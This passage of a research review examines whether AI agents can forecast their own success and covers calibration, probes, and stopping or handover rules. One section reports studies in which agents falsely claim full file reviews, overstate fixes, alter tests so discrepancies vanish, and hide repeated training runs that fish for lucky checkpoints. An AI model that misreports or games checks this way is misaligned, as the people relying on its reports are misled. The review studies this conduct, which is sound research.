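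Luo and colleagues' detection rates also cover only the first round of checks. GPT-5.5 gained 29 percentage points between its first complete solution and the end of the run. Repairing errors it caught in the first round accounts for about 19 of these points. Most of the rest must come from wrong solutions that the agent fixed later, after they had passed the first round.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) classified the reasons why agents' own tests missed faults in failed programs for finite element analysis, a method of simulating how structures respond to loads. The most common problems were generic consistency checks and tests that left out relevant conditions. In 28.5% of cases, the program and the calculation used to check it shared the same mistake or untested assumption. In 12%, the agent found a discrepancy and then changed the test, or its reading of the result,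 so that the discrepancy disappeared. In another 6%, the agent changed the program after testing and submitted it without checking it again.

A separate reviewer avoids some of these problems but can use far more tokens. *Vestrum* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds agents, reports several attempts to add a review of finished work. A reviewer that ran adversarial test cases raised the score on one task from 11 to between 13 and 15 out of 15, but it made no clear difference over six tasks and used 3.2 times as many tokens. Another, which attacked the delivered code with executable probes, improved two tasks and used 18 to 43 times as many tokens. A second model call that acted as an outside reviewer didn't improve the result of any hidden check. These were small development trials, but they fit the pattern in the larger studies, where executing the code finds faults that reading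 it misses.

Models can also be trained to check their work better. Luo and colleagues had a small model produce a solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the small model on the stronger one's part of the run. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on TerminalBench from 46% to 63%, while training on the stronger model's complete runs raised it only to 55%. Part of the gain to 63% came from better first solutions rather than better checking.

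### Reports that overstate success

Most users read an agent's closing message, which usually states or implies that the work is done, and never ask for a probability. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that agents often confidently submit patches that fail the tests, and that they tend to repeat the same wrong fix when they try again. Agreement between repeated attempts is therefore poor evidence that the fix is right.

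In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents with the record of what each agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent said its repair ensured that a database's tables would exist before the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's new routine had been discarding all of its own database commands.

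Agents sometimes overstate their success because they mistakenly believe a repair works. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoided this ambiguity by checking agents' claims about their own actions. They asked 12 models to review collections of files small enough to fit in the model's context, and used the record of tool calls to see which files the agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one distinctive line of it.

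In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not look at every file. In 53% of these runs it explicitly claimed to have reviewed every file, and in another 27% it did not mention the files it had skipped. Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of its 100 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 34. Grok-4.6 did so in 8, but did not mention the skipped files in 54. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file.

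The information needed for an accurate report was in the agent's record, so these failures are weak evidence about its ability to forecast. They are a reason to check reports against the record, which a model can do rather well. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the work before it. Its macro-F1, an average of its accuracy scores for faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93%. The same model scored about 80% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

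Open-ended work may have no test that would expose an inflated report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new training method. Sol achieved 15% of the gain of a recent method invented by people, and Fable achieved none. Both repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets a useless method score well by luck, and their transcripts show that they recognised this. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented borrowed or ineffective ideas as the source of the results.

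### Do the findings hold for newer models?

The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested are about a year old, and some of those in Barkan and colleagues' study are older. Studies of newer models mostly measure other things, such as whether a check catches an error or whether a report is true, but they do show that overstatement has persisted through several generations of models. Owen and Bye found it in GPT-6 Astra, which did not disclose that it had based its method on published work, and in Claude Fable 5.1, which presented a change as its main novelty even though the change had contributed little. According to Smyth and colleagues, the system cards (safety reports published with each release) for Anthropic's Claude 5 models now include scores for false claims of completion, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours it found in coding work.

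The size of the overconfidence, however, depends on how often the agent succeeds. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of its tasks, so its average forecast of 73% was 38 points too high. On TerminalBench 2.1, where GPT-5.5 solved 79% of the tasks, a reviewer that gave every solution a 73% chance would have been slightly underconfident. As agents improve, their stated confidence can therefore get closer to their actual success rate on a given benchmark even if they get no better at judging their own work, and the gap can widen again on harder tasks.

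Discrimination is the better test of self-knowledge, and the newer evidence on it is not encouraging. Luo and colleagues found that the four strongest agents caught between 49 and 58% of their wrong first solutions, while the six weaker ones caught between 63 and 72%. Stronger agents make fewer errors, and those they make are probably subtler. They were much better than the weaker agents at repairing the errors they caught.

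## Training forecasts and reading them from a model's internals

Most of the forecasts described so far came from agents not trained to make them. Training can improve an agent's stated forecasts. Researchers can also leave the agent unchanged and fit a separate statistical model that predicts the outcome from the agent's token probabilities or internal activations. All three methods learn from the results of past runs, so any of them could learn to recognise hard tasks without learning to recognise failing attempts.

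### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Hathidara used reinforcement learning to train agents built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In each of 120 rounds, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks. At every step it wrote an action and its confidence c that the attempt would succeed. When the attempt ended, its outcome Y (1 or 0) became the label for all its steps, and each step earned the reward

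1 − (c − Y)²

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each step's reward with the average for the same task and makes above-average outputs more likely.

The agent's reward is 1 − (c − Y)², where c is its forecast and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. This uses the same squared difference as the Brier score, and its average is highest when c equals the true chance of success, p. Suppose two of the six attempts at a task succeed, and nothing yet distinguishes them from the other four. A forecast of 33% then earns 0.78 on average, 40% earns 0.77 and 90% earns 0.46. A reward of 1 − |c − Y| would instead favor extreme forecasts. Its average is 1 − p − c(1 − 2p), so the agent does best by saying 0% whenever p is below 50% and 100% whenever p is above 50%.

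Under the squared reward alone, an agent could earn the maximum by failing every task and forecasting a 0% chance of success. Hathidara's method discourages this by also rewarding success. In the main experiment, the trained agents solved 19 to 20% of their tasks, about as many as before training.

### Forecasts on recorded runs

Hathidara first tried a version that needed less compute and used recorded runs of the untrained model. The model saw a run up to some step, then produced the next action and a forecast. It earned part of its reward for matching the recorded action and part for the forecast. The table gives AUROCs on runs kept out of training, for household tasks (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and a simulated shop (WebShop).

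| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Token entropy, untrained | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The untrained scores are near chance partly because the model often gave no number, and Hathidara counted a missing number as 50%. On the steps where the model gave a number, the AUROC was 0.61 on ALFWorld and 0.62 on TextWorld, so training improved the forecasts themselves by less than the table suggests. The WebShop scores are imprecise because they rest on only about 20 steps from successful runs.

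A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output beat the trained forecasts on ALFWorld and TextWorld. But the trained forecasts did contain information beyond these two features. After Hathidara statistically removed whatever the features could predict, the trained forecasts still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained forecasts scored 0.48 to 0.53.

The last row of the table gives a stronger reason to doubt the value of training. Token entropy, which requires no training, scored 0.71 on ALFWorld, 0.59 on TextWorld and 0.81 on WebShop with step number and length removed, so trained forecasts were clearly better only on TextWorld. Hathidara reports that stated confidence beat entropy everywhere after training, but that is partly because training made the model's entropy a worse predictor.

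The form of the reward made little difference to how well the forecasts ranked successful runs above failed ones. On WebShop, six forms, including the absolute-error version that encourages extreme forecasts, gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88. Training without a forecasting reward gave 0.56. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, these results don't show that all six forms produce calibrated probabilities.

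### Four comparisons

Hathidara calculates the AUROC in four ways, each comparing different steps, to separate the three reasons described earlier for higher confidence in successful runs.

| Comparison | Steps compared | What can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a success with any step of a failure | Easy tasks, progress of the attempt, position in the run |
| Between tasks | The same pairs, using each task's average confidence | Easy tasks |
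| Within a task | Steps of successful and failed attempts at one task | Progress of the attempt, position in the run |
| Within a task, at the same step | As above, with equal step numbers | Progress of the attempt |

The between-task comparison gives every step of a task the same score, so two attempts at that task always tie and the agent gets no credit for telling them apart. The within-task comparison does give that credit, because it compares attempts that face the same difficulty.

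Comparing attempts at the same task does not remove the effect of step number. An agent might lower its confidence by two points at every step, whatever happens. If a successful attempt ends after 10 steps and a failed one runs to the limit of 30, most of the low scores come from the failed attempt, so the AUROC is high even though the confidence depends only on the step number. At any step they share, the two attempts have the same confidence, so the fourth comparison correctly gives 0.5.

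The recorded data had only one attempt per task, so Hathidara made these comparisons on live runs.

### What training changed on live runs

On ALFWorld, Hathidara trained four versions of the agent with slightly different forecasting rewards. A fifth version, the control, earned a reward for writing its confidence in the right format but none for accuracy. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 in the first four versions but didn't improve in the control.

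Much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Failed runs lasted longer than successful ones, so only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful runs. The untrained agent's average forecast was 48%, while the trained agents' averages were 8 to 16%. Over whole runs, the trained agents' Brier scores were 0.044 to 0.054, hardly better than always forecasting the base rate. In the first three steps they did slightly better than a constant forecast, scoring 0.137 to 0.157 against 0.15 to 0.16.

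Some of the remaining error probably comes from the reward. None of the four versions used the squared reward alone. One of them added 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which pays the agent for staying away from 0 and 100%. Setting the derivative of the combined reward to zero gives a best answer of

(p + 0.2) / 1.4

instead of p. An agent certain to fail should then say 14%. This version's average forecast was 16%, and its calibration error was 0.115. Two versions that instead rewarded distance from the group's average forecast had errors of about 0.05.

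The four comparisons show what else the agents learned.

| AUROC | Untrained | Format-only control | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Within a task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Within a task, same step, all steps | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 to 0.69 |

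The pooled score rose in all four versions, but within a task none improved significantly on the untrained agent, and none met the success criterion Hathidara set in advance. The untrained agent could already predict the outcomes of its attempts to some extent, with a score of 0.63 at equal step numbers (95% interval 0.57 to 0.72).

Training mainly taught the agent to recognise hard tasks sooner. Before training, with random sampling switched off, the agent gave a confidence of exactly 50% at the first step of every task in a sample of 64. It told hard tasks from easy ones only after seeing the results of its first actions. After training, the pooled AUROC at the first step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, while comparisons within a task at that step stayed at chance. Ranking whole tasks by confidence over the first three steps was barely more useful than before. The most confident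 half of tasks had a success rate of 36% before training and 35 to 36% after it.

Hathidara suggests that the training method itself favours this kind of learning. When all six attempts at a task fail, every step gets the same label, and the agent learns to give that task a low forecast from the start. It can learn to tell successful attempts from failed ones only on tasks with mixed results. But the evidence that training didn't improve foresight is weak too, because only 7 to 13 tasks had mixed results both before and after training.

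On TextWorld, the within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three, and both gains were statistically significant. This is a small exception, since the trained agent's score over the first three steps was only 0.51, up from 0.48, and the format-only control reached 0.52. Hathidara doesn't credit the gains to the forecasting reward, because the experiment couldn't separate the reward's effect from the effect of writing the number more reliably.

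It is unclear whether larger models would learn more. A 14-billion-parameter version improved its pooled AUROC on ALFWorld from 0.70 to 0.73, but this gain could be due to chance. Too few of its tasks had mixed results to measure foresight.

### Fitting a calibrator to a finished run

Retraining is impossible for most people who use an agent through a company's service. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang and colleagues instead leave the agent alone and fit a small statistical model, called a calibrator, to the token probabilities of its past runs. For each run they calculate 48 features:

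- 19 describe change, such as the rise in average token probability between the first and last steps.
- 14 describe the first and last steps alone, including how evenly the probabilities are spread.
- 10 describe stability, such as how much that spread varies from step to step.
- 5 describe the run's shape, including the number of steps and the tokens per step.

The calibrator multiplies each feature x_i by a weight w_i, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

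1 / (1 + e^(−(b + w_1x_1 + … + w_48x_48)))

The researchers choose b and the weights to fit the known outcomes of past runs. A reduced version sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero and keeps an average of 5 to 23 features, depending on the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues tested the calibrator on eight benchmarks of 165 to 500 questions each. Most were factual, mathematical or scientific questions that the agent could answer using code and web searches, so the runs were not long tasks in METR's sense. The table gives the reduced version's results on SimpleQA (factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and HLE (expert-level questions).

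| | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| AUROC, best average of token probabilities | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| AUROC, calibrator | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Calibration error, stated confidence | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Calibration error, calibrator | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

On HLE, calibration error fell almost to zero while the AUROC barely changed, so most of that improvement again came from learning how often the agent succeeds. The AUROC gains on SimpleQA and GPQA are better evidence that the pattern of probabilities across a run is informative. With only 100 to 400 SimpleQA runs, the simple model also had lower and steadier errors than neural networks trained on the same outcomes.

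No single feature was the best predictor everywhere. Features of the first or last step most often had the largest weight, especially on GPQA, where hesitation at the end of a long chain of reasoning was a strong sign of failure. But the last step is available only once the run is over. Zhang and colleagues used complete runs in their tests. They suggest fitting versions of the calibrator to partial runs, and they prove that the best possible forecast can't get worse on average as the calibrator is given more of a run.

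They also applied calibrators to benchmarks that were absent from the training data.

| Trained on | Used on | AUROC | AUROC if trained on the target | Calibration error | Error if trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Seven benchmarks | GAIA | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

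Calibrators transferred well between SimpleQA and HotpotQA, which both involve looking up facts. When a calibrator fitted to MMLU-Pro, a broad set of academic questions, was applied to HLE, the ranking carried over fully but the forecasts were off by 50 points on average. HLE is much harder, so a calibrator fitted to easier questions has the wrong base rate. A user would therefore need some outcomes from the new task to correct the overall level of the forecasts.

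Zhang and colleagues present the calibrator in the last row as a step towards a general calibrator, because its calibration error on GAIA was lower than that of a calibrator trained on GAIA. But its Brier score was 0.245, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50% and worse than the 0.233 from the calibrator trained on GAIA.

The study had only one run per question, so it can't separate a calibrator's ability to predict how a particular run will end from its ability to detect hard questions. One result suggests that difficulty plays a large part. On 3,446 runs pooled from seven benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.84, higher than the reduced calibrator achieved on any single benchmark (0.64 to 0.82). In the pooled data, a calibrator can raise its AUROC by detecting that a run comes from a hard benchmark. The five features of the run's shape gave an AUROC of 0.78 on their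 own.

### Reading hidden activations

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token it reads or writes. These may contain information about the task's likely outcome that doesn't show in the words or their probabilities. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations, here to predict success or failure.

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested two ways of doing this. They ran three coding models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 200 Bash command-line tasks, 1,014 SQL database queries and 971 small Python problems, with at most ten turns per task.

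Their first method, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, measures how the activations move during a run. The researchers record the activations at the end of the task description, the reasoning, the action and the feedback. They calculate how much the activations change from each record to the next, in direction and relative to their starting size. They also compare the direct distance from start to finish with the total distance travelled. The total is much longer if the activations keep returning to where they were. A logistic model like the one above predicts success from 28 such features.

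The other method, the Action Representation Probe, uses the content of the activations instead of their movement. It works in four stages:

1. Take the final layer's activations at the last token of each action, leaving out the command that submits the answer.
2. Average them over the run.
3. Compress the average, which can contain thousands of numbers, to the 64 combinations that vary most between runs.
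4. Fit a logistic model to those 64 numbers, then rescale its output with Platt scaling.

For comparison, Mammen and colleagues fitted one model to the average token probability and another to Zhang and colleagues' 48 features. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models.

| | Bash | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Zhang and colleagues' 48 features | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
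| Latent Trajectory Dynamics | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Action Representation Probe | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

In all nine combinations of model and task type, one of the two activation methods had the best AUROC and the best Brier score. The Action Representation Probe accounts for most of this advantage. It beat the 48 features in eight of the nine combinations, while Latent Trajectory Dynamics beat them in five and matched their average of 0.70. How far the activations move seems about as informative as the token probabilities, while their content is more informative than either.

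A probe that reads content could also be picking up the difficulty of the task. The activations at an action reflect the whole conversation so far, including the task description, and averaging them over the run keeps whatever stays the same throughout. The SQL tasks include many questions about the same databases. If questions about one database appeared in both the training and the test data, the probe could have learned which databases are hard. Mammen and colleagues also ran each task only once per model, with random sampling switched off, so they could not compare two attempts at the same task by the same model.

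Probes can predict the outcome of a run from the model's activations before the run starts or while it is under way. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on activations at the end of the instructions, before the model wrote anything, so these probes can only estimate how hard the question is for the model. Ruan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the first six rounds of a run, using the activations at the end of that round's action. Adding token probabilities, output length and error counts to their probes gave no improvement, so the activations already contained the predictive information in those signals.

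There is more doubt about whether such probes can detect a failing attempt. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) found that probes on a coding agent's activations could predict the result of an edit up to 25 steps ahead, but a probe could do this by detecting that a task is hard and predicting that edits will keep failing. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on runs from the same collection and found, as described earlier, that the probes could barely separate successful from failed attempts at the same task early on. The activations indicated which software project the agent was working on, with an AUROC of up to 1.00, and tracked the length of the conversation almost perfectly. Three simple measures of length outperformed the best probe in the pooled comparison but scored 0.50, no better than chance, within a task.

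### Choosing between the methods

| | Trained statements | Calibrator on token probabilities | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights, for the training | Token probabilities | Activations, so usually the weights |
| Runs with known outcomes | About 2,900 live runs on 45 tasks | 165 to 500 per benchmark | 200 to 1,014 per model and task type |
| Forecasts during a run | At every step | Possible, but tested only on complete runs | After each round, with a probe for that round |
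| New kinds of task | Separate training for each environment | Ranking often carries over, calibration often doesn't | Separate probe for each environment |

Trained statements need the most work in advance, but they give the forecast in ordinary text that anyone can read. Training one ALFWorld agent took Hathidara about eight hours on a single GPU. The calibrator is the only one of the three that works with a closed model, and only if the provider supplies token probabilities. Probes need little computation because the model produces the activations anyway. Mammen and colleagues estimate that their probe would add less than 0.05 milliseconds per prediction. But they tested it by replaying stored runs, because fast serving software normally discards activations as soon as the model has chosen a token.

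All three methods may add little when there is a record of earlier attempts at the same task. In a collection of runs by 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted each outcome from the same model's other attempts at the task, with a pooled AUROC of 0.89. Adding features of the complete run raised the AUROC to 0.92 but left the Brier score at 0.10. The methods can help more on new tasks, where recognising difficulty is useful in itself.

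Hathidara concludes that better predictions of whether an attempt will succeed will require training that contrasts attempts at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor this way, using only pairs of successful and failed runs by the same Llama model on the same task. The predictor, which relied on the agent's observed behaviour, had a within-task AUROC of 0.53 after one turn, 0.54 after three and 0.55 after five.

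## Using the forecast to stop, retry or hand over

At any point in a run, the person in charge can let the agent continue, make it reconsider its next action, restart it, hand the task to a person or a stronger model, or give up. A success forecast helps with this choice, which also depends on the cost and likely result of each alternative.

### A stopping rule

Suppose success is worth V, finishing the run will cost another K, and the forecast c_t is accurate. Continuing is then worth c_t × V − K on average. If the best alternative is worth B after its own costs, continuing is better when

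c_t > (B + K) / V

The rule leaves out money already spent because no choice gets it back. A run that will probably fail can still be well worth finishing. If success is worth $20, finishing costs $2 and the only alternative is to give up (B = 0), the agent should continue unless its forecast chance of success is below 10%.

Now suppose a fresh run would cost $4 and succeed 35% of the time. Restarting is worth 0.35 × $20 − $4 = $3, which raises the cut-off to 25%. The cut-off also rises if a failed run does damage, for instance because someone relies on a wrong result. If that damage costs L, the rule becomes

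c_t > (B + K + L) / (V + L)

If L is $20 and the alternative is giving up, the agent should stop when its forecast chance of finishing is below 55%. Both versions stop slightly too early because they leave out the option of continuing for a few steps and deciding again with better information.

The rule needs calibrated forecasts. An overconfident agent's forecasts would rarely fall below a 25% cut-off, so the user first has to correct them or choose the cut-off from the outcomes of past runs.

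Deciding whether to restart also requires an estimate of how a fresh run would do on the same task. If the forecast only measures how hard the task is, it can support giving up or handing over, but not restarting, because a second run would probably fail too.

### Why a low forecast is not enough

Lin and colleagues express the choice as an intervention advantage, which compares an intervention i with letting the agent continue from the same history h_t:

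A_i(h_t) = E[U | do(i), h_t] − E[U | continue, h_t]

Here U is the value of the outcome and E is its average. Intervening makes sense when its advantage outweighs the resources it uses. If the intervention always has the same value, as giving up does in the first example, a cut-off on the forecast is the best policy. But interventions usually help some runs more than others. An agent that has opened the wrong file and one that has emailed the wrong person might both have a 20% chance of success, but a person who takes over can easily correct only the first mistake.

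The same reasoning applies to calling a human. Lin and colleagues point out that the best cases to hand over are those where the expert's advantage over the agent is large enough to justify asking, and these aren't always the cases where the agent is least certain. If the agent is unsure what the user wants, it may need to ask only one question.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how often runs with similar forecasts need different interventions. They replayed two small agents' runs on ALFWorld's household tasks up to a chosen step, then separately tried continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. The predicted risks overlapped between the cases best handed over and those best abandoned, so no cut-off could separate them.

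The researchers then trained one predictor on whether the agent would fail and another on the value of handing over. Both used the same 26 features, type of model and method for choosing cut-offs. Regret, the average shortfall from the best available action, was 0.51 with the failure predictor and 0.09 with the handover predictor. Better calibration couldn't close such a gap. In a separate test, correcting a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.46 to 0.01 but left regret unchanged, because the correction kept the runs in the same order.

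Those experiments used an idealised expert. In a live test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took over instead.

| | Tasks handed over | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over or quit based on predicted failure | 48% | 37% |
| Hand over or quit based on predicted results of each action | 35% | 45% |
| Hand over every task | 100% | 40% |

The controllers in the first two rows differed in more than their training labels, and the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better handovers and how much from better decisions to quit. On the study's scale, where a failure subtracts as much as a success adds, the better controller scored only 0.03 more than quitting every task immediately. Gains were also small on mathematics and multi-document questions, where the intervention was to have the same model check its answer.

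### When intervening makes things worse

An intervention can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. The success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only if p is greater than d / (r + d). Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, use this condition to explain why an accurate failure predictor can do harm.

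In one study, a small model trained to predict failure from an agent's steps had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks held out from training. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. On HotpotQA, these interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35 and 39%. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 57% to between 50 and 55%, and GLM-4.7's fell by at most 4 points. The AUROC was measured on only 21 tasks, so it may largely reflect differences in task difficulty, and predicting that a task is hard doesn't show that undoing one action will help.

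Most of the harm came from the interventions themselves. In one test on Qwen3-8B, intervening at random steps gave a 49% success rate, compared with 51% when interventions were just as frequent but the predictor chose the steps. Nearly all the ruined runs involved an intervention at the first or second step, often when the agent already had the right answer. More specific feedback didn't reliably help. Replacing the standard warning with an explanation written for the situation raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 50% to 54%, still below its original 57%, but lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 37% to 25%.

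Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without the intervention before deploying it. In their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen3-8B, intervention rescued 12% of failing runs and ruined 56% of successful ones. At those rates, it should help only if more than 82% of runs fail without it, and 89% did. On the full set of 202 tasks, adding warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

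The pilot is sensible, but its two rates partly reflect chance. An agent with mixed results on a task may succeed once and fail the next time without any intervention, and the pilot would count that failure as a run ruined by the intervention. The overall change in success is therefore more reliable than a threshold carried over to tasks with a different failure rate.

### Stopping halfway or checking at the end

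The table shows how the low-confidence warnings that Li and colleagues tested on research agents would perform on 100 runs, 62 of which fail. The figures are only illustrative because they are based on averages over models and question sets with different failure rates.

| Runs flagged | Failures flagged, of 62 | Successes flagged, of 38 | Success rate of the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence below 80% halfway | 38 | 18 | 46% |
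| Confidence below 80% at the end | 29 | 1 or 2 | 52% |
| Confidence below 90% at the end | 47 | 6 | 68% |

Stopping flagged runs at the halfway point would lose nearly half of the successes. It would also be a poor way to save money. If all runs cost the same, finishing a flagged run costs half as much as a fresh run, and it succeeds 32% of the time, compared with 38% for a fresh run. The money for one fresh run would therefore finish two flagged runs, which yield 0.64 successes on average instead of 0.38. Starting afresh would yield more successes for the same money only if fewer than 19% of the flagged runs were going to succeed.

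A check at the end can't reduce the cost of the first run. But with the 80% cut-off, nearly all the money spent on retries would go to tasks where the first answer was wrong.

### Reflecting during the run: AUQ

In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (AUQ), Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) have the agent write a confidence and an explanation of its doubts with every action. Both stay in its history, where they can influence later steps. If the confidence falls below a cut-off, the agent reconsiders the action before carrying it out, in three parallel attempts with an instruction to address those doubts.

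Each candidate action's score is the total confidence of the attempts that chose it, divided by three. If two attempts choose to open the fridge, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and one chooses to open a drawer, with a confidence of 0.9, opening the fridge scores 0.5 and opening the drawer scores 0.3. If the best score is too low and the agent has been working from only its most recent steps, it reads the full history and tries again.

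The researchers tested AUQ on 140 ALFWorld tasks and 140 tasks in the simulated shop WebShop.

| Success rate | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Agent checks every action | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Majority vote on every action | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| AUQ, recorded doubts only | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| AUQ, reflection only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Full AUQ | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Reflection accounts for most of the gain. Full AUQ solved seven or eight more tasks in each set than majority voting did. Adding it to an existing system that used Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the score for written research reports from 50.6 to 52.0.

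The researchers describe AUQ as correcting 14.3% of the ordinary agent's failures and losing 3.6% of its successes. These figures match the ALFWorld results only if they are shares of all 140 tasks, which would mean that AUQ gained 20 tasks and lost 5. On that reading, it rescued 39% of failures and ruined 6% of successes, so by Vasudev and colleagues' condition it would help whenever more than about 13% of runs fail. The balance of rescued to ruined runs is far better than in Vasudev and colleagues' pilot, and it shows that intervening during a run isn't always harmful.

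Reflection can make an agent falsely confident. It often raised the agent's confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones, partly because the successful runs started with higher confidence. Still, confidence at the end of AUQ's ALFWorld runs predicted success with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.91 for the ordinary agent.

### Restarting after the run: BrowseConf

*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a research agent finish its task and then state its confidence in the answer. If the confidence reaches a cut-off, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise the agent tries again, up to a total of ten attempts. If no attempt reaches the cut-off, the system returns the answer with the highest confidence.

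The researchers choose the cut-off using separate practice questions. It is the lowest confidence above which answers are more accurate than average by a chosen percentage. The agent's confidence therefore doesn't need to match its actual accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right only 53% of the time when its confidence was 90 to 94%, but it was almost never right when its confidence was below 70%.

One version, BrowseConf-Zero, starts every attempt from scratch. Another, BrowseConf-Neg, lists the rejected answers and asks for a different one. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of attempts in brackets.

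| | gpt-oss-120b, BrowseComp | gpt-oss-120b, BrowseComp-zh | DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp-zh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% (1) | 38.0% (1) | 29.5% (1) | 51.1% (1) |
| Most common of ten answers | 47.5% (10) | 50.5% (10) | 36.7% (10) | 59.9% (10) |
| BrowseConf-Zero | 52.1% (3.8) | 51.6% (2.3) | 41.3% (5.7) | 59.2% (3.4) |
| BrowseConf-Neg | 54.5% (3.9) | 54.0% (2.4) | 41.8% (5.7) | 54.3% (3.7) |

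BrowseConf-Zero beat or nearly matched the ten-run vote with about a quarter to just over half as many attempts. BrowseConf-Neg did well except with DeepSeek-V3.1 on the Chinese questions, where it did worse than starting from scratch. This may be because the model's first answer was right about half the time, so telling it to find a different answer would sometimes steer it away from the correct one.

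### The two methods compared

Li and colleagues ran AUQ and BrowseConf-Neg with two models on the same three sets of research questions. They counted every step, including AUQ's reflections and all of BrowseConf's retries. At similar numbers of steps, BrowseConf-Neg was more accurate with both models on all three sets, and its accuracy kept rising as they allowed more retries. They therefore recommend that research agents finish their runs and restart when final confidence is low.

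The recommendation is reasonable for this kind of work, but the comparison doesn't show how well AUQ can perform. Li and colleagues triggered reflection below 80% confidence, whereas AUQ's defaults are 85% for ordinary tasks and 95% for research. AUQ also strictly requires only an estimate of whether more thought would improve the next action, not a forecast of the final outcome, so it could still work even though confidence is a weak early predictor of success.

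Restarting is easy when a failed run leaves no changes to undo, as in web research, or in software repair on a disposable copy of the code. If the agent was working at a command line, someone must first restore any files and settings it changed.

If the agent can send emails, make payments or change a live database, low confidence at the end of the run may come too late to prevent damage. Lin and colleagues note that handing over is most valuable before an irreversible action. A user can require approval for each such action, or withhold permission for whole types of action before the run begins. Withholding permission limits the damage even when the agent's confidence is badly wrong.

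### Accepting only the surest runs

Instead of trying to rescue doubtful runs, a user can accept only those in which the agent is most confident and decline the others. This is called selective execution. If the base rate is b and the user wants a success rate of g among accepted runs, even a perfect forecaster must decline at least

1 − b/g

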